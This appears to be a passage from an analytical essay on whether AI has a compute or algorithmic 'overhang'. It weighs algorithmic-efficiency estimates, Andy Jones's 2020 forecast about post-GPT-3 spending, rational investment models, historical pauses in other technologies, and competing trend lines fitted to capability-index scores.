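The speedrun keeps the training data fixed. Gundlach estimated that better data, and better use of it, would bring the total improvement to around 300-fold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would allow for the effects of scale. For roughly GPT-2's level of performance over the same seven years, published figures range from 1.5 to 2.8 orders of magnitude.

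Multiplying separate improvements together can also overestimate the total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data alone gave a 12-fold saving, and newer methods alone gave a 3.7-fold saving. Multiplying these gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined saving of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. For Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

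Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without much harm. If so, the gains from better data could shrink as models grow while the gains from better algorithms increase, and a single multiplier measured on small models would be a poor guide to what a big cluster could do.

### Catching up and going further

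The estimates for recent models are even further apart. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the ends of that interval, two years of algorithmic progress on an unchanged cluster would produce a gap of 0.6 or 3.4 orders of magnitude.

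Ho's central estimate is that methods become ten times more efficient each year, which he finds hard to explain. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models don't look that different. He thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data and from algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

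The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level of capability was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The rate differs between capability levels, so the overall figure depends on how much weight each level gets.

Reaching a level that other models have already reached can take much less compute than getting there first. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT with about 3 percent of its training compute. This was possible only because BERT already existed. Distillation can't fully explain fast progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled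 models still found high rates. But where it does explain the reduction in compute, it lets developers catch up with the best models but not surpass them.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses three estimates that the compute or cost needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Two are about training, and the third is about running finished models, which he thinks has become cheaper mostly through distillation. He argues that the close match is a coincidence.

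An overhang in existing hardware should be measured by the gain at the scale of that hardware. Suppose a developer in 2012 had enough hardware for a training run of 10^16 FLOP and obtained all the algorithms of 2023. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the developer would gain a factor of 20. Using the factor of 3,360 for the largest models of 2023 would overstate this overhang more than a hundredfold, although both factors are for the same algorithms over the same years.

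Claims about the future are harder to check. A new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 in a small experiment might cut it by a factor of 1,000 on a cluster that can supply 10^27 FLOP, or hardly at all. An overhang of "two orders of magnitude" means little unless the person claiming it specifies what level of performance the models have to reach and how much hardware is available.

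## Is there an overhang when developers spend less than they rationally would?

Hardware and algorithms limit what a developer could build, but someone also has to decide to pay for it. Another possible baseline is therefore the amount a well-informed developer would spend on training. If actual spending is far below that amount but could reach it within months of a change of mind, there is an overhang.

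The best-known argument of this kind is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Two months later, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that companies could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

Jones defines an overhang as an unnoticed ability to build transformative AI, but his argument is mostly about budgets, which doesn't quite fit that definition. Developers aren't irrational for not paying for something they haven't realised is possible. A large budget shows only what a company can afford, so to show that companies were spending too little, Jones has to compare them with a developer who had seen GPT-3 and understood what it meant.

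The definition is also about transformative AI, but the budgets only show that somebody could afford a much larger model. Jones thought it plausible, but not certain, that a successor with 1,000 times the compute would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities.

### Jones's sums

Jones used estimates that GPT-3 took about $5 million of compute to train and perhaps another $10 million of labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones rounded the total to $100 billion. A $1 billion project would take 1 percent of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was further from the market.

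The price of compute affects how much larger a model $1 billion would buy. Jones measured compute in PFLOPS-days. One PFLOPS-day is 10^15 floating-point operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PFLOPS-days.

The $5 million estimate is based on V100s, the data-centre GPUs of the time, at $10,000 each and 30 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10^15 operations a second takes 33 of them, which cost about $330,000, or roughly $900 a day over a year. Jones rounded this to $1,000 per PFLOPS-day. For a lower limit, Jones used a $1,000 gaming card whose specialised circuits could do 125 trillion operations a second. Eight of those reach the same speed for $22 a day over a year, which Jones rounded to $25. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept developers from getting near $25, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

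| Price per PFLOPS-day | Cost of 100 times GPT-3's compute | Cost of 1,000 times | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $364 million | $3.6 billion | 275 times GPT-3 |
| $100 | $36 million | $364 million | 2,700 times GPT-3 |
| $25 | $9 million | $91 million | 11,000 times GPT-3 |

Jones concluded that technology companies' existing budgets could plausibly support models with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in the very near term. The lower end would not require cheaper compute, and the upper end would cost $1 billion if the price of compute fell to about $275 per petaflop/s-day.

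Chip supply and networking could also have limited larger projects. GPT-3's $5 million of chips was about 1 percent of what NVIDIA, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A project 100 times larger would therefore have used a whole quarter's sales, and several companies could not have done this at once. Jones thought it would be hard to raise production within months. Connecting 500,000 GPUs was also a very different problem from connecting 500. Jones didn't know how serious this problem was, but thought engineers could probably design around it. They might not, however, be able to test their designs within months.

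Data seemed less of a problem, because a model with 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books contain more words than that. More worryingly, OpenAI's own researchers expected the pattern of performance improving with scale to break down at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Jones suspected that this predicted limit came from testing on short passages of text and might not apply to longer ones.

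Jones also considered whether the investment would be profitable. A trained model has no protection like a drug patent, so if many companies built one, competition would push the profit towards zero and nobody would have much reason to spend $1 billion. Jones doubted that this would matter while there was so much human work left to replace.

These sums are good evidence that a few companies could afford a much larger model, but weaker evidence that it would arrive within months, because Jones conceded that chips and networking might both take longer.

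### What developers did after GPT-3

Compute for the largest models was already doubling every 3.5 months, according to Jones, mostly because of rising investment. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about 23 months, and a thousandfold increase takes about 35 months. A model with 100 times GPT-3's compute in the spring of 2022 would therefore have been on trend. Only a faster rise would have been evidence that GPT-3 had prompted companies to close a gap suddenly. Jones later said that "measured in months" meant 18 months at most, which would have required a doubling every 2.7 months for a hundredfold increase.

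Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of the largest models since then. The last two columns of the table show how large a model each growth rate, starting from GPT-3, would have predicted for the same date.

| Model | Date | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3 | At 4 to 5 times a year | At a 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
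| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3 | 9 to 13 | 42 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 13 to 20 | 80 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68 | 48 to 90 | 770 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | 130 to 290 | 4,400 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,130 | 700 to 2,000 | 75,000 |

Eighteen months after Jones wrote, the largest model had used about three times as much compute as GPT-3. Gemini Ultra was the first to pass 100 times GPT-3's compute, nearly three and a half years after Jones wrote, and Grok 3 was the first to pass 1,000 times, more than a year after that. Compute grew more slowly than the trend Jones cited, and much more slowly than it would have in a sudden jump.

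The rate of 4 to 5 times a year comes from Epoch AI, which found that it roughly predicts the size of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But Epoch AI estimated the rate from data that included the later models, so this is not quite a successful forecast. Using only models released before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 26 and 220 times GPT-3, a wide range, with the actual figure of 68 well inside it. An ordinary trend was a better predictor of what developers would do than the budget they could afford, though a forecaster in 2020 would still have had to choose the right trend.

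Epoch AI's data also suggest that Jones expected an acceleration just as the growth of language models' compute was slowing. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year from 2017, close to the factor of 10.8 that a 3.5-month doubling implies. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds but caught up around the middle of 2020, and growth among the largest language models then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. The date is uncertain by a year or more in each direction, but if it is about right, GPT-3 came at the end of this catch-up period, and Jones projected that period's pace forward.

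Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and agreed that events had fallen well short of what Jones had feared. Jones still thought a model ten times larger was possible within the 18 months, but not one 100 times larger. Jones had reacted strongly to GPT-3 and assumed this reaction was close to typical, when it was an outlier. Jones still believed there was an overhang of orders of magnitude, in the sense that companies could spend vastly more on AI projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had turned out to be much harder than expected.

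This position is consistent, because the rational-spending baseline is based on what a project would be worth, and companies can ignore a good investment for years. But that also makes the size of the gap a poor guide to when anyone will close it. Jones's forecast also depended on executives changing their minds quickly, and there was little evidence that they would.

### Did Google lack conviction or know-how?

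One of Jones's readers asked why Google had not trained such a model already. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and the company had far more money than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments and expanded on the reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In gwern's view, Google's AI groups had the hardware, the budgets and the people but, unlike OpenAI's leaders, did not believe that simply making neural networks larger would make them generally intelligent. Gwern considered the necessary sums small by the standards of big science, estimating that scaling GPT-3 up 100 times would cost at most 1 percent as much as the Manhattan Project.

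According to gwern, Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had different reasons for doubt. Google Brain was practical and funded speculative projects only if it expected to use the results in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to rebuild the brain's abilities one module at a time, and thought that each module still had to be invented. Its funding was secure, so it didn't need to commit everything to one idea. Gwern adds that OpenAI could not win by using DeepMind's methods, so it had little to lose by trying its own.

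There is some good evidence that developers have spent less than they rationally would. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, according to Epoch AI, and gwern notes that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. So DeepMind was willing to pay for a very large project when it believed in the method. Yet in October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, gwern could find no new model close to its size.

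Google's co-founder has since said something similar. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after it published the Transformer paper eight years earlier. In the longer quotation in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he adds that the company did not necessarily invest in scaling up compute, and was afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things. That fear is a different explanation from gwern's. A company with a valuable reputation may have more to lose from an embarrassing product than a start-up does, even if both expect the technology to work equally well.

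The opposing explanation is that rivals did not know how to do it. One of Jones's readers suggested that engineers might have to train a model with 100 billion parameters to learn how to train one with a trillion. Another thought returns depended on specific breakthroughs and guessed that "we don't scale because we can't currently scale". gwern partly accepted this, warning readers never to underestimate the amount of "tweaking and special sauce" that copying OpenAI would take. The AlphaGo comparison is also weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI points out, most of that compute went into simulating games to produce training data, so it is not evidence that DeepMind could already train one enormous language model.

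We can't tell from the announcement dates how much of the delay came from a lack of conviction. Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a larger model 17 months after GPT-3, and DeepMind did so after 19. Two years after GPT-3, gwern judged that both of Google's groups had moved enormously towards scaling, and that DeepMind had done so fairly quickly. If DeepMind changed its mind in 2020, much of its delay was the time it took to build and publish the model, but lack of conviction explains more of it if the change came in 2021.

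OpenAI is a more informative case because it had plenty of conviction, yet GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3 and used 68 times as much compute, not 100 or 1,000 times. Something other than belief must have held it back, whether money, chips or know-how. gwern's explanation accounts well for why Google did not build GPT-3 first, but not for why nobody built a model 100 times larger in 2021.

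The way Google divided its computers among research teams may also have kept it from making GPT-3. The podcast Latent Space interviewed David Luan, a former OpenAI vice-president who later led Google's work on language models, about why Google "couldn't" make GPT-3. Summify's online summary of the interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, blames the way the company allocated resources internally, through a "Brain Credit Marketplace". If each team could get only a modest share of the computers, none could have trained GPT-3, even though the company could have paid for it many times over. A calculation based on Google's total budget would not account for this.

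### Rational for whom, and when?

These explanations imply different overhangs. If Google underestimated a good investment, it was spending less than a well-informed company would have. If it could not have trained a larger model successfully, any extra spending would have been wasted, and the amount it spent may have been about right.

Even when everyone agrees about the engineering, what counts as rational spending can depend on whose beliefs are used. One reader asked Jones whether there was more than a 30 percent chance that Google was right to hold back for the next five years or so. Jones agreed that the chance was at least that high, but thought it would still be crazy not to spend $1 billion on the remaining 70 percent, because the prize was being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. A sceptic might have put the chance of success much lower.

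A technology can also be worth a trillion dollars to the world but much less to the company that develops it, especially if competitors can copy it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would create $1 trillion of value if it worked. Jones put the chance of success at 70 percent, and the sceptic puts it at 5 percent. If training the model isn't worth $1 billion to the developer, its best choice is to keep spending $5 million, the amount OpenAI spent on compute for GPT-3.

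| Chance of success | Benefit that counts | Expected benefit | Rational spending | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | All of it | $700 billion | $1 billion | 2.3 |
| 70% | The developer's 1 percent | $7 billion | $1 billion | 2.3 |
| 70% | The developer's 0.1 percent | $700 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 5% | All of it | $50 billion | $1 billion | 2.3 |
| 5% | The developer's 1 percent | $500 million | $5 million | 0 |

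The sceptic's project leaves no overhang if only the company's profit counts, but an overhang of more than two orders of magnitude if the benefit to everyone counts. Jones's argument is about companies, so profit is the relevant measure. The argument is fairly robust on that measure, because expected profit is positive as long as the chance of success multiplied by the company's share of the value is more than 0.1 percent. But the calculation depends on the trillion-dollar figure, which was a guess in 2020.

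Computer owners may also have uses for their machines that they value more than AI. gwern describes a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected supercomputers powerful enough for AI to exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work they considered more important, such as physics simulations. An AI researcher might call this an overhang even if a physicist thought the machines were already being put to good use.

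Finally, spending that looks too low in hindsight may have been reasonable given what developers knew at the time. Brin made his judgement eight years later, after OpenAI had shown what the Transformer could do. Even gwern, who became one of the strongest advocates of scaling, thought before GPT-3 that the gains from scale were starting to tail off and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The gains continued with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

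The size of the overhang therefore depends on when the knowledge used to judge the spending became available. Google had been underinvesting since 2017 judging by what Brin knew in 2025, but it is not clear that anyone was underinvesting judging by what gwern believed in early 2020. Jones wrote after GPT-3's results were public, which makes the claim of underinvestment much stronger for the second half of 2020 than for earlier years. A forecaster can measure present spending only against what people know now, not what they will learn later.

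### A model that would spend $25 trillion

The largest gap of this kind comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates how investment in AI might affect the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of effective compute. This lets AI take over a larger share of the tasks that people do, and lets more digital workers perform each task. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

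In GATE, an imaginary planner who controls the world's spending decides how much to invest. The planner tries to maximize the total value of people's consumption, counting future consumption for somewhat less than present consumption. In the default version, the planner also knows exactly how AI will develop. GATE therefore calculates how much investment would be best for the world, not how much would be most profitable for a company.

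By that standard, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) attributes this high figure mainly to the about $50 trillion the world pays for labour each year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, getting there sooner would be worth an enormous amount. OpenAI and its partners had committed $500 billion to Stargate, their data-centre project. The model's figure is 50 times as large, a gap of 1.7 orders of magnitude.

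The model has optional settings that make the planner less ideal. One reduces the return on research, because a company cannot capture all the benefits of its discoveries. This setting alone hardly changes investment in 2025. When Potlogea and Ho also gave the planner a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. That is still around $16 trillion, or about 30 times the Stargate commitment.

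Potlogea and Ho were not sure why real investors spend so much less. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes, might not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or might be following one another. Investors might also see something important that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little, though they said this had to be weighed against the harm AI development might do. Someone who thinks faster AI development would be dangerous could accept every number in the model and still conclude that the world was investing too much.

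There are good reasons not to treat $25 trillion as the size of an overhang. The default model predicted that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. Epoch AI called the investment figure dubious in its essay on lead times. It also estimated that supplying a laboratory with about $300 billion or more of compute would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. GATE makes very rapid construction expensive but does not model these delays in much detail. Even if $25 trillion had been the right amount to spend, nobody could have turned it into working computers that year.

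Economists can also work backward from what companies actually invest in AI to how much more productive they would have to become to justify it. Jessica Wachter described this method in a conference call hosted by The Capitol Forum. Wachter acknowledged that companies can make mistakes. But as long as the calculation assumes they haven't, the gap between actual and rational spending is zero, however much or little they spend. GATE finds an enormous gap because it calculates rational spending from a model of the economy instead of inferring it from what investors actually spend.

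### Why investors go one step at a time

Epoch AI argues that investors would not increase spending a thousandfold at once, even if they could, because they don't know what the return will be and a mistake at that scale would be extremely expensive. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer increases of about tenfold, so they can see what the products earn after each one before paying for the next.

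The other reason is that each step takes longer than the last. A laboratory can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes around half a year, and a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years. A project costing $10 billion to $30 billion may also need its own power plant, which brings the wait to two or three years. Investors therefore wait longer to find out whether each step was worthwhile. Epoch AI estimated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

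These delays can shrink. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for several stages at once. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a product. The slowdown had not yet appeared in the leading laboratories' budgets in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

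A simple example shows when going step by step is worthwhile. Suppose a developer thinks a $1 billion training run has a 70 percent chance of success, and a $100 million trial would show in advance whether it will work. Running the trial first lowers the expected cost from $1 billion to $800 million, which is $100 million for the trial plus 70 percent of $1 billion. But the trial also delays the full run in the 70 percent of cases where the run succeeds, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $290 million in those cases ($200 million divided by 0.7).

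A developer racing for a trillion-dollar market might lose far more than that by waiting, so Jones's advice to spend $1 billion at once could still be right. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, though, the trial saves $800 million on average, so it is worthwhile unless the delay would cost more than $8 billion. The case for caution also gets stronger as the project grows. With a 70 percent chance of success and the same proportions, a trial for a $1 trillion project would save $200 billion on average.

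If a developer has good reasons to wait for the results of a trial, it is already spending what a well-informed developer would spend. Measured against rational spending, there is no overhang, however much money the developer has. It may still spend less than it could afford, but that gap is measured against a different baseline, and it would be a mistake to call it irrational.

However, the rational amount to spend can change quickly. On the day a $100 million trial succeeds, it may become rational to spend $1 billion, which would create a new overhang. How suddenly AI then improves depends on how soon the developer can spend the money. If it can rent or buy the chips, the larger model might follow within a year. If it first has to build a data centre and a power plant, other people will have two or three years' warning.

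## Is there an overhang when progress falls below its trend?

Deciding how much a developer should spend requires guessing about profits and what people knew at the time. Using a trend line seems to avoid those guesses. A forecaster draws a line through past measurements, extends it to the present, and calls any shortfall an overhang.

The trend line shows where progress would be if it had kept its old pace. A forecaster who thinks people could reach that point quickly has to assume that whatever drove the old progress kept building up during the stall, in a form that somebody can use as soon as the stall ends. Often only part of it does. Suppose the largest training run has grown fourfold a year, with cheaper chips contributing a factor of 1.5 and bigger budgets the rest, and then stays the same size for two years. On the old trend, it would now be 16 times larger, a gap of 1.2 orders of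 magnitude. But if chips kept improving at the same rate, the old budget would buy only 2.25 times as much compute, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. Closing the rest of the gap would take a budget about seven times larger, which is no easier to raise after the stall than before it.

### A search through other technologies

People worried that chips would keep improving during a pause in AI development, so that AI would leap back to its old trend afterwards. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for other technologies that had done this.

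He searched two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. The other collection has 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress, most of which track only record performances. He looked at several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the original trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause (an exogenous pause) and better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

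The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but didn't quite reach the trend line Heninger had fitted to 1920 through 1940 before another pause.

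Jet engines improved while the technology that could have used them stood still. The war explains only the first few years of this 24-year pause. Armed forces had priority for jet engines, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. So for most of the pause, people who wanted to break the record could not have caught up with the trend, even though the engines existed. Few people were trying, either. Heninger notes that the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and suspects that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

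The graph that looked most like an overhang was for optical cables. The amount of data they could carry over a distance rose steadily, paused, and then rose quickly back to the trend. The pause had a technical cause. Each generation of cables improved quickly and then levelled off until engineers changed the design. Most new generations needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators had a similar history, with three waves of progress as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

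Heninger excluded both technologies because no policy had caused their pauses. They also show that progress can fall below its trend without creating an overhang. The trend line correctly predicted where optical cables would end up, but while cables were below it, there was no unused ability to build better ones because engineers had not yet solved the problems.

Alcohol in the United States seemed a promising case, since Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, because taxes, incomes and habits also affect how much people drink.

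Heninger concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang after an exogenous pause. He still considered one possible for AI, but thought progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His short answer to the title's question was "No", which one reader thought too strong because the search had found one partial match.

### Nuclear power at a millionth of the price

Heninger also used nuclear power to argue that people do not expect overhangs elsewhere. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend and construction costs rose dramatically. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They do not say that reactors would become a million times cheaper, which is what Heninger gets by extending the old trend to 2023. (Some copies of his essay give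 the figure as "106", because the exponent in 10^6 has lost its formatting.)

The figure of a million can be checked against the caption of his graph. According to the caption, the trend implies a further hundredfold fall in cost between 2000 and 2023, or about 18 percent a year. At that rate, costs would have fallen about 100,000-fold over the 57 years from 1966 to 2023. They actually rose about tenfold, so costs in 2023 were about a million times what the trend implies. On the trend, a reactor that now costs $10 billion would cost $10,000.

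| Baseline for nuclear construction costs | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| What the industry achieved in the 1960s | 1 |
| The 1960s trend, extended to 2023 | 6 |

Heninger fitted the line to four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and he concedes that nuclear power would probably have departed from it eventually anyway. The example is therefore a rather unfair test of whether overhangs occur, because hardly anyone would defend this line as a measure of what was possible. It is a good argument against extending a trend without asking what would keep it going, since a reactor can't cost less than its concrete and steel, whatever the regulators do.

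One reader thought nuclear power was a clear case of overhang, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The same reader expected that if the rules changed, growth would be slow at first, while the country rebuilt the industry from scratch, and faster later. That forecast is reasonable, but people would have plenty of warning if the gap took decades to close.

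### Warships after the treaties

A reader raised the most serious counterexample, the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. The resulting treaty largely stopped the great powers from building new battleships while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system ended in 1936 and war came, the United States built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. If a small escort carrier counts as 30 percent of a full-sized one, as the reader assumed, the country started the war with the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers and built another 61, more than eight times as many.

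Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps for Italy's, but not for any other great power. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with supply ships and seemed at some points to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also doubted that tonnage was the right measure, because it depends mostly on what share of income a country decides to spend on its navy.

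Another participant made what seems to me the decisive point, that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan.

An eightfold increase from a low starting level shows how fast a rich country can build carriers in wartime. To attribute that increase to the treaty, we would need to know how many carriers the country would have built in the same war without the treaty.

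The first reader also objected more generally that an overhang doesn't require a full return to the old trend. A technology can grow unusually fast after a pause and still be behind where it would have been without one. Heninger looked for full returns, so he could have missed some smaller bursts, although he did notice at least one, in the land speed record.

### How much can a lack of examples show?

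Heninger offered some tentative explanations for finding so little. Bans often outlast their original purpose, and governments that lift a ban tend to keep some of its restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. A ban can also drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled workers. Finally, the technology may account for much of the demand for its inputs, in which case a pause slows their development too.

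If bans rarely end cleanly, there will be few chances to observe catch-up, but that is not evidence about what would happen after one that did. Of these explanations, only the loss of workers, investors and demand for inputs is a reason to expect slow growth even after a clean end.

How much a failure to find catch-up shows depends on the number of suitable pauses examined, meaning long exogenous pauses after a clear trend. If catch-up follows a share p of them, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. With three suitable pauses, the probability of finding no catch-up would be above 5 percent even if it normally followed as many as 63 percent of them. With 30 pauses, that maximum share drops to about 10 percent, and with 300 to 1 percent. Heninger examined several hundred graphs, but he doesn't report how many contained a suitable pause, and he describes only a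 handful. His search is therefore good evidence against overhangs being common in history, but much weaker evidence about what happens in the rare cases where a pause is completely lifted.

AI might also be an unusual case. A comment on AI Impacts' blog argued that the bottleneck for many technologies is research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. For AI the bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper regardless. Heninger's point about demand partly answers this. Very fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chipmakers would be unlikely to expand at that rate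 if their largest customers stopped buying.

Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. That is a reason to be careful about applying averages from other technologies to AI. It doesn't directly support the comment's argument, though, because part of the fall comes from better models, which a pause would delay. How much of the fall would remain depends on the kind of pause.

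### Six lines through the same scores

Even without a pause, people have to choose which trend to extend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

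On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's line had predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from roughly 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, but this moved recent models' scores by only about one point on average.

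The conclusion depends on which trend line is used. The table compares the score of 174 with six predictions for the day the model was released. Epoch AI fitted the two lines that separate reasoning from non-reasoning models. The other four are simple calculations from Epoch AI's published scores, using only models that set a record when they came out.

| What the forecaster extends | Predicted score | Actual score minus prediction |
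|---|---|---|
| Straight line, non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 146 | 28 |
| Straight line, all record-holders, March 2023 to June 2026 | 167 | 7 |
| Straight line, reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 168 | 6 |
| Straight line, record-holders, December 2025 to June 2026 | 170 | 4 |
| Quadratic curve, all record-holders, March 2023 to June 2026 | 173.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line through two records, February and April 2026 | 176 | −2 |

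A forecaster who uses the last row would find a small overhang on the day AI set a new record. People do forecast from a line through two points, although it is a poor method. In December 2026, Lifland pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A reader extended the line from Claude Opus 5 through Claude Opus 5.5 and replied that the unreleased model's score was on trend.

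The quadratic is harder to dismiss because it uses the same scores as the straight line that missed by seven points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

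Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. In an earlier analysis of data going back to 2021, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 and found that progress had sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Whether progress appears to have accelerated depends on the metric too. Epoch AI found an acceleration in its index, in a combined mathematics score, and in the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It found none in WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, although there were few early results to compare with. The metrics that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to do better.

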